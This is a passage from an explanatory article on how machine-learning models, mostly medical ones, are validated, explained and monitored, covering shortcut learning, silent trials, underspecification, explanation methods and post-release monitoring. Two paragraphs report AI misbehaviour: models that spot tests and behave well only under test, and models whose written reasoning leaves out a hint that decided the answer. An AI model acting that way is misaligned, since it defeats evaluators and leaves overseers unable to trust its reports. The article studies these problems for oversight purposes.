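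The pneumonia network could therefore have used the hospital as a shortcut. To find out whether it did, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5% pneumonia at both, the AUROC was 0.739 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the held-out images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had just 39 pneumonia cases, but with the uneven split, the gap of 0.26 between the held-out and Indiana results is too large to be explained by chance.

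Training and testing at one hospital does not remove the danger. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images later.

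### What external sites, silent running and trials add

External validation exposes a shortcut that stops working at the new site, but it is much less useful against one that works everywhere. Zech and colleagues warn that a model can exploit common medical practice and perform well at other hospitals, yet still be of little use to doctors. The asthma rule would have passed external validation at any hospital that treated asthma patients in the same way.

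External validation also uses old records, as Deng and colleagues point out, so it cannot show whether a model's inputs will be available when staff need a prediction. A hospital can check this through silent running, in which it connects the model to live data and stores the predictions where clinicians cannot see them.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. On a random fifth of the original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. The team then ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, it flagged every kidney as blocked.

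The new patients were younger, and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right side, so the team adjusted the model for age and side, which raised the AUROC to 0.51. The main cause of the low score was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. More testing on the original files would not have revealed this fault, because they were already JPEGs. The team had now used the new patients to repair the model, so they needed others for an independent test. They retrained the model and ran it silently on another 202 patients, with an AUROC of about 0.91.

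Silent running can also expose badly chosen test cases. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for connecting models to hospital records, gives the example of researchers who exclude patients for reasons that become known only after the prediction, even though a live model has to score those patients too. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that a silent run also lets a hospital estimate how many alerts staff would receive. There is no agreed standard for conducting one, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital that predicts how long children will stay, which ran silently for six months and 1,052 admissions.

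A silent trial would not have exposed the asthma error either, because clinicians cannot see the predictions and so care does not change. A prospective trial changes care and could have exposed the error, though at some risk to its patients. Randomised trials are also expensive, which is one reason *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends silent trials beforehand.

A trial measures the combined effect of the model and the people who use it, which can't be learned by testing the model alone. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to a language model reasoned no better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although the model by itself did better than both groups.

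### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Any network trained on the pooled X-rays could score better by recognising the hospital. In other cases, a model that uses a shortcut scores about as well as one that does not, so training may produce either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

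A simple epidemic model illustrates the idea. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.3 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.25, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, while the second predicts about 53%.

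The result of training a neural network can depend on the random seed, a number that determines details such as the starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. On the standard test, the 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated photos.

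The same thing happened with a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina. Ten copies of the model varied more on a type of camera that none had trained on than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new camera. Only 287 images came from that camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation.

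D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check particular behaviours that the standard test does not cover. A tester can compare results between groups, change the conditions (for example by using a new camera), or alter one detail of an input and see whether the output changes. Each result applies to only one trained model, so a hospital that retrains a model should repeat the tests, even if it uses the same code and data. In a set of stress tests for language models, a good result on one test was usually a poor predictor of results on the others, so a developer who forgets to test for a problem cannot rely on the other tests to reveal it.

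### Subgroups hidden by an average

A model can also do badly on some types of cases in its test set without anyone noticing. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, which is easy to see on an X-ray. The AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain are the ones a doctor most needs to find, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

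A model can perform very well on average and still do poorly on some kinds of cases. A hip fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994 missed 1.9% of all fractures but 10% of the subtle ones, which doctors are more likely to need help with.

They compare three ways of finding such subgroups:

- An expert lists the important subgroups in advance and labels the test cases accordingly. This works only for subgroups the expert thinks of.
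- An expert looks through the model's errors for a pattern. A radiologist discovered the chest drain problem this way, but a reviewer can easily overlook a rare subgroup.
- A program sorts the cases into clusters of similar images, and a person inspects the clusters with the most errors. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters were not informative.

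Breaking validation results down by age, sex and hospital is relatively easy, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that failures do not always correspond to the information developers have. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped chest X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail, a category no hospital records. Models' performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and make-up. Models often did much worse on images with an unusual balance than on the rest, but occasionally did better, so an unusual balance warrants investigation but does not prove there is a problem.

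### How much zero failures prove

Some subgroups of the test cases will be small, and a model that makes no errors in them may still have a substantial failure rate. If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/n for all but very small samples.

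For a subgroup of 60 cases with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/60, or 5%. A model that fails on one in twenty of these patients would still have roughly a 5% chance of passing all 60 tests. A single failure would raise the bound to about 8%. To show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without a failure.

The relevant sample size is often smaller than the subgroup. A model can miss a disease only in someone who has it, so if 6 of the 60 patients are ill, n is 6 for the miss rate. Kwong and colleagues report that their final model detected all six blocked kidneys in girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. The approximation 3/n is too rough for a sample this small, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39% on the miss rate.

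The tests also have to be independent. The last silent run in Toronto covered 711 kidney examinations but only 202 patients, and whatever makes one scan of a child hard to read may also affect that child's next scan. The bound applies only to cases like the ones tested. It would not have covered PNG files, no matter how many JPEG images the model had classified correctly.

### Testing language models

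Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and this text may include the questions and answers of published tests. This form of leakage is called contamination. A model that has seen the answers can score well without being able to solve similar problems. Testers therefore write new questions, keep test questions private or change the details of familiar ones.

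*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, but publishes only 112 of them. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle despite a changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. A correct answer to a famous riddle is therefore poor evidence of reasoning, although these errors do not prove that the model had memorised the original. Because the remaining questions are private, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes.

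Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, as Rao and colleagues note in their work on monitoring. A test question may contain clues, such as an unusually tidy scenario, and a model's behaviour can depend on those clues as it can on any other part of the input. More questions of the same kind would not help, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass 3,000 of them, and the 3/n bound would not apply to real use. Testers can make tests harder to detect by using material from real use, but they cannot easily prove that they have succeeded.

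Language models can also give different answers to the same question, which a score based on one try per question does not reveal. Kelly and colleagues arranged their questions in 136 groups of four close variants and gave each question to 18 models six times. They then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for a total of sixteen correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. A model that is correct on five of six tries has an average accuracy of 83% but scores only 5/15, or 33%, on this measure. The score for a group is the product of the figures for its four variants.

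The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. When all sixteen answers had to be right, they averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Small differences between models grew on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 when all sixteen answers had to be right.

If errors were spread at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question would reveal the unstable answers, but finding the consistent errors requires variants of the question.

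These figures do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions answered wrongly by at least one of the models they used while writing the test. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them repeatedly or on the variants. Still, comparing the two scores is useful for anyone who plans to run a model thousands of times without checking each answer.

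### What a good test result leaves open

A test score does not show how a model reached its right answers. The network that recognised Mount Sinai's X-rays ranked many cases correctly by doing so, and its AUROC of 0.931 did not distinguish these rankings from ones based on signs of pneumonia in the lungs. Zech and colleagues could separate the two explanations because they already suspected that the hospital was influencing the predictions and could design an experiment to test this. A shortcut that nobody suspects is unlikely to be tested this way, so finding it may require examining what the model relies on.

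A test result also depends on the conditions of the test, which may change. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that models built before the COVID-19 pandemic performed unpredictably once it began. Much smaller changes can also invalidate a test result. If the Toronto hospital had switched from JPEG to PNG files the day after a successful trial, the original model's AUROC could have fallen to 0.50 without any change in the model or the patients.

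## Explanations of what a model relies on

Reviewers use explanations to look for shortcuts that validation missed. In experiments so far, explanations have been fairly good for confirming suspected shortcuts but poor for finding unsuspected ones.

A logistic regression needs no separate explanation method, because anyone can read its weights. For neural networks, developers use post hoc methods, which they apply after training.

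### Feature attribution and Shapley values

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its part in a prediction. The best-known version comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. In a model, the features are the team and the prediction is the winnings. The Shapley value of feature i is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

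Here n is the number of features, the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's average prediction given only the values of the features in S. The second bracket is the change in that prediction from adding feature i. The first bracket weights these changes so that their sum is the average change over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose a pneumonia model uses only age and asthma, and predicts a 10% risk of death on average. For an 85-year-old with asthma, it predicts 25% given only the age, 6% given only the asthma, and 15% given both.

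- Age adds 15 points if it comes first (from 10% to 25%) and 9 if it comes second (from 6% to 15%), so its Shapley value is 12.
- Asthma takes off 4 points if it comes first (from 10% to 6%) and 10 if it comes second (from 25% to 15%), so its Shapley value is −7.

The two values add up to 5, the difference between this patient's 15% and the average of 10%. A doctor who sees −7 beside "asthma" has reason to ask questions, but the number only describes the model and doesn't mean that asthma protects anyone.

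The pneumonia records have 46 features, which form about 70 trillion sets, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of sets or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. They also need a rule for filling in the features left out of each set, and the rule can change the result. Suppose the model uses only asthma, but the records also have an inhaler column that always matches the asthma column. If the program fills in missing values from patients who match on the features in the set, the inhaler column reveals the asthma value, and each column gets half the credit. If it fills them in from patients picked at random, the inhaler column correctly gets no credit, but the model has to score combinations that never occur in the data, such as asthma without an inhaler.

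For images, developers often use gradients instead. The gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Developers calculate it for every pixel and display the results as a heatmap. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backprop keeps only positive signals in the calculation, which gives sharper pictures.

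### Concepts, training examples and counterfactuals

A heatmap shows where a network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A concept test asks about something a person can name, such as stripes. The usual method, TCAV, has four steps:

1. A person collects images that show the concept and other images that do not.
2. A program records the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for both sets of images.
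3. The program finds the direction in these numbers that best separates the two sets.
4. For each image of a class, it checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for the class. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would.

Training-point ranking orders training examples by their estimated effect on a prediction. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how the error on one test case would change if a given training example had slightly more weight in training. If the most influential examples for a hand X-ray all have the same hospital tag, a reviewer may suspect that the model relies on the tag.

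A counterfactual is a version of the input with the smallest change that flips the model's decision. For images, a second model generates the altered picture. If it flips the classifier's decision from "not smiling" to "smiling" by changing a watermark without changing the mouth, the classifier depends on the watermark.

Somebody has to think of a concept before testing whether a model relies on it, while a heatmap or a counterfactual can in principle reveal something unexpected.

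### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Researchers had published successes with explanations, such as a heatmap that showed a network recognising wolves by the snow behind them, but other studies found that people struggled to spot such shortcuts with explanations. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on networks in which they had planted shortcuts.

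They used hand X-rays labelled by bone maturity, along with knee X-rays and photos of dog breeds. In each training set, they added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class only. A network trained on the hand X-rays might then learn that a tag means "pre-puberty".

To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they calculated its spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the affected class, added the signal, and measured the fraction that the network then moved into that class. If adding the tag moved 180 out of 200 X-rays into "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. Networks between the two cut-offs were in neither group,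 so the experiment concerned very strong shortcuts.

The researchers then compared explanations of the two kinds of network using three reliability measures, one of which has a variant. For heatmaps, each measure is a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for random ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four heatmap methods for the tag on hand X-rays.

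| Measure | Heatmaps compared | What a high value means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Spurious network on tagged images; an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag | The method confirms a suspected shortcut | 0.65–0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks, both on untagged images | A user who has no tagged images sees nothing unusual | 0.35–0.75 |
| False alarm | Normal and spurious networks, both on tagged images | A sound network looks defective | 0.51–0.68 |
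| False alarm, variant | Normal network on tagged images; the ideal heatmap | A sound network seems to rely on the tag | 0.46–0.61 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when a network relied on it, so they could confirm a visible shortcut, but they were much less useful for the blur. They also marked the tag on networks that did not rely on it, so a reviewer looking at a highlighted tag could hardly have told which network was defective. For dog breeds, the plain gradient method's heatmaps matched the ideal heatmap slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71).

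Guided Backprop performed best at confirming a known tag and worst on the other measures. Its sharp pictures looked similar whether or not the network had a shortcut.

The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. They were between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the four methods, so the two networks' heatmaps differed even on untagged images. But a reviewer normally has no sound copy of the network for comparison, and would not know that a slightly different pattern over the finger bones meant a problem with hospital tags. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could not reliably reveal an unknown shortcut.

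Concept tests detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps. They failed to detect the blur even when it was tested for. Tests for only ordinary medical concepts could not distinguish the spurious networks from the normal ones. Training-point ranking put more tagged examples near the top for a spurious network, but only if the user chose a tagged image to explain.

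### Two hundred people look for the shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that the networks might use spurious signals. Participants saw predictions with one kind of explanation, or with none, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") how likely they were to recommend the network. The table gives the median ratings.

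| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave the spurious network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only predictions. This is a real effect, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so a network with that rating might still go into use. Only people who had both a warning and a concept test clearly rejected the spurious network. People who saw training-point rankings rated both networks 3 in every condition, so the rankings made them more cautious without helping them tell the networks apart.

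### The information may be there without being visible

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the similarity measures were a poor way to judge explanations. They applied the measures to heatmaps made of pure noise, which scored 0.965 for detecting a known signal, almost as high as perfect heatmaps. The measures also used different units for heatmaps, concepts and training examples, so they could not be used to compare the three kinds of method.

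Researchers have proposed replacing the human reviewer with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 200 networks on simple computer-generated shapes, 100 that used the signal and 100 that did not. A classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then labelled explanations from the other 60 networks as "spurious" or "not spurious". Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing gives 0.5.

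Every method scored above 0.5. On one set of shapes, heatmaps scored from 0.72 to 0.83 depending on the signal, and training-point rankings scored from 0.80 to 0.89. On the other set, heatmaps scored at least 0.987. In that set, they scored almost as high on images that lacked the signal and belonged to unrelated classes, where people could see nothing suspicious.

This result fits with the finding that people miss unknown shortcuts, because explanations can contain evidence that a person cannot see, at least for simple shapes. But the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted by whether they used this signal. A hospital that could build such a collection would already know which shortcut to look for. The score measures how much information an explanation contains, and nobody has shown that a classifier trained on one kind of shortcut could recognise a different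 one in a medical model.

An apparent false alarm in an explanation can reflect a real but harmless influence on the model. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a test that added a cough to speech recordings, which a model sorted by emotion. The explanations located the cough well, with an average AUROC of 0.92, but they also gave it some importance in a model trained on clean recordings. The researchers thought this reasonable, because that model's training data probably contained few coughs and the unfamiliar sound may have slightly affected its scores. A heatmap alone may therefore not show whether removing a highlighted region would change the decision.

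### Correcting shortcuts with explanations

Explanations can also help repair a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five repair methods on images. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) The task was deliberately hard. Most training sets had 800 images, and in the most imbalanced ones the shortcut gave the right answer for 98% of each class. Each group for which it gave the wrong answer had 8 training images and 2 images in the validation set used to choose between versions of a model.

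One task was to tell dark squares from bright ones, with background brightness as a shortcut. Before repair, a network scored 97.5% on validation images with the same shortcut and 51.1% on a test set where the background was uninformative.

Two of the repair methods use no explanations. One gives more weight to the groups for which the shortcut fails, and the other retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. Two others find the direction in the network's activations that represents the shortcut, as a concept test does, then either suppress it or penalise the network for using it. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates images that flip the network's decision and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If only the background has changed, the image is added to the training set with its original label, which trains the network to ignore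 the background.

Explanation-based methods had the highest average accuracy across groups on eight of the nine datasets, and one of them, counterfactual knowledge distillation, was best on six. It raised accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% on the squares dataset. On one set of tissue images from different hospitals, it brought no improvement, and retraining the last layer worked best.

The size of this advantage may be overstated. Bender co-invented the winning method. The teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on balanced data, and a real project would not have such a network. The retraining method also had to reuse images that the network had already learned, although its inventors recommend fresh ones.

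All the methods except the winner also needed a group label for each image. The researchers tried to find the groups with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps so that a person can look for different decision strategies. They obtained usable groups for only five of the nine datasets. SpRAy sorted the squares almost perfectly, but on photos of smiling faces with a watermark, only 20% of the images in one of its small groups belonged there. It never found the groups when the shortcut was a person's gender.

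Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most of the clusters by hand after a long search for good settings. They knew which shortcut they had planted, and doubt that someone who didn't know this could have done the same. SpRAy also revealed some correlations they had not planted, including a black bar across some of the tissue images. Such a discovery would be useful in an audit, but a conspicuous one can distract the reviewer from a more important shortcut.

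### Proposing a shortcut and then testing it

Several tools from 2026 treat a suspicious pattern as a hypothesis and change the input to test it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, applied this approach to language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their tool works as follows:

1. A large language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains *never*". It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
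2. A program runs the code on the training data and keeps patterns that are clearly associated with a label, both in one part of the data and in a separate part.
3. It checks whether the model under review predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second one checks the edits.
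5. If the edits lower the predicted probability of the associated label by a large enough margin, the tool reports that the model relies on the pattern.

The first two steps are a kind of data audit, and the later ones show why a data audit is not enough. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT relied on nine, and RoBERTa, trained on the same examples, relied on six. Neither model relied on one of the strongest associations in the data, which involved "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second.

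To check for false alarms, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the tool on film reviews, where words of praise predict a positive label for the right reason. None of the 13 patterns they could test counted as a shortcut. The tool can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, which excludes tone and topic. Editing a sentence may also change more than the pattern. In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

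Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, used language models to describe the sounds that a classifier relies on. Their program silences parts of a recording to find the moments that most affect the classifier, and six language models that can process audio describe those moments. Another language model then looks for descriptions that recur across a class. For an applause classifier trained on clips that also contained laughter, the leading description was "laughter".

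The researchers knew which shortcuts the classifiers had learned because they had also tested them on clips without the accompanying sound. A classifier trained to recognise liquids in clips with female speech had an average recall of 0.85, which fell to 0.58 without the speech. Four of the five classifiers had learned a shortcut, and the descriptions clearly exposed three of them. For the fourth, which involved birds recorded in wind, the program produced only "continuous sound", which a reviewer would have to investigate. The program produced no false alarm for the fifth classifier, which had not learned to use the ticking of clocks to recognise dogs. Explanation methods need this kind of test, but five cases are too few to estimate a miss rate.

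In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) sort heatmaps into recurring patterns and then mask parts of the images to see whether the predictions depend on those parts. This can reveal a shortcut that affects only some images, which an average heatmap would hide. But the user has to name a sensitive attribute in advance and train a model to recognise it.

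### Clinicians and biased predictions

Explanations might also help a model's users notice when it is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

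Participants saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. Half the participants also saw heatmaps. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the university's account (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

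Without a model, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The heatmaps therefore recovered about 2 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is possible, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave accuracy about 4 points below what participants achieved without a model.

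The explanations may have failed partly because they were heatmaps. To recognise the bias, a clinician had to see a highlight over the bones, realise that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was treating age as a sign of pneumonia. A line reading "age over 80: +30 points" would have been easier to understand. The trial did not test such explanations, so it is weaker evidence against them than against heatmaps.

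Other studies also found small benefits from explanations. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with a model's predictions, and 88.5% accurate with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

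Explanations should help most when they tell people something they could not easily see for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed experiments on two text tasks to estimate this benefit. Explanations reliably helped people detect deception but added little when people judged whether a review was positive, probably because most readers can do that unaided.

### A language model's written reasoning

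Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text may leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks like an explanation. A model learns to write it in the same way that it learns to write anything else.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for faithful reasoning. The reasoning must determine the answer (sufficiency), it must contain everything in the prompt that affected the answer (completeness), and changing it must change the answer (necessity). For example, if a model chooses A because the prompt mentions that a professor thinks the answer is A, but its reasoning discusses only chemistry, the reasoning is incomplete even if the chemistry is sound.

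In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a test in which researchers put a hint, sometimes a wrong one, in the prompt and checked whether a model that used the hint mentioned it in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to the news site The Decoder. The rates fell to 20% and 29% for potentially harmful prompts, and were also lower for harder questions. Someone relying on the reasoning to detect the hint's influence would have missed it 75% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

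Both models are now old, and the test may not suit newer ones. Anthropic has since reported that some later models no longer follow such hints, in which case there is no hint use to disclose in their reasoning.

Some of the evidence on reasoning is more positive. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three models trained to reason were much more faithful than ordinary ones, although it used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. This affects how to interpret hint tests, because a model given the answer does not need to reason. A long calculation is probably a better guide to how the model reached its answer than a few sentences justifying a simple choice. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that models can keep writing long after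 they have settled on an answer.

A tester can check whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the part that was removed or altered. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead translates the model's internal computation into words at each step and trains a classifier to recognise the patterns that accompany unfaithful reasoning. This method requires access to the model's internals.

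### The dispute over the worth of explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An explanation of an opaque model is a simplification, so it must be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because users can read the model itself. She also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate, especially on tables of meaningful features.

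The pneumonia case supports this position because a doctor could see the asthma effect in Caruana and colleagues' readable model and remove it. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) uses the same case to argue that medicine needs explanations. But readable models are harder to build for X-rays or free text, where a single pixel or word means little.

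Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, by contrast, argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual decision, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation. A heatmap may highlight the right part of a lung without showing whether the model detected pneumonia there or something else, and people tend to assume it detected what they would have looked for. The clinician trial, published two years later, supports their doubts about using explanations in patient care. But a hospital relying on validation would have missed the asthma error.

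A third position is that explanations should be used during development and review to suggest hypotheses for other safeguards to test. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a huge number of hospital records, without anyone selecting the features first. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted death. Few people would have thought to test for this, but once they knew about it, the developers could retrain the model without the feature or test it at a hospital where priests visit every patient.

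The third position fits the experiments best, at least for models that nobody can read directly. People in Adebayo and colleagues' study did poorly when they judged a network from explanations alone, while tools such as UNMASK check each suspicion against the model's behaviour. A suspicious explanation is worth investigating even if many turn out to be false alarms, because changing an input and running the model again usually takes little work. An explanation that looks normal deserves much less weight, since networks with strong shortcuts often produced normal-looking explanations.

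Changing an input can show that a model relies on a feature, but not whether it should. If a reviewer changes "asthma" from yes to no and the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia rises, the model certainly relies on asthma. But the reviewer will see why this is dangerous only if they know that patients with asthma died less often in the training data because they received intensive care.

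## Monitoring after release

A model can pass its tests, produce sensible explanations and still fail a year later, because patients, equipment and treatments change while the model stays the same. Monitoring can reveal such failures, but it protects people only if someone acts on the results, which takes several steps.

### From a log to a repair

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
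| Log | The system stores each input, score and model version, and staff later add the outcome. | Separate computers keep separate logs, and nobody can match a score to its outcome. |
| Compute | A program turns the records into a figure, such as this month's miss rate. | An average hides a failure in a small group. |
| Compare | The program compares the figure with a threshold. | A strict threshold causes constant false alarms, and a loose one lets real failures through. |
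| Alert | A message goes to a person. | The person ignores it because the last twenty were false alarms. |
| Investigate | Someone looks for the cause. | Several causes fit the same alert. |
| Act | Staff repair the data, retrain the model or switch it off. | Nobody has agreed in advance who may do this. |

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources. It found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the work of choosing measures and investigating alerts. The most frequently mentioned difficulty was locating the cause of a problem in a system with many connected parts (31 sources), followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30). Badly set thresholds and missing outcomes each came up in 15 sources. These counts show how often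 sources mention a difficulty, which may differ from how often it occurs.

An example from Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, shows why investigation is hard. A website uses a model to predict which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, which triggers an alert. There are three possible explanations:

- A marketing campaign for older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, so the engineer can wait.
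- A competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, so the model needs retraining.
- Someone has changed the format of the data, so the engineer needs to repair the software that feeds the model.

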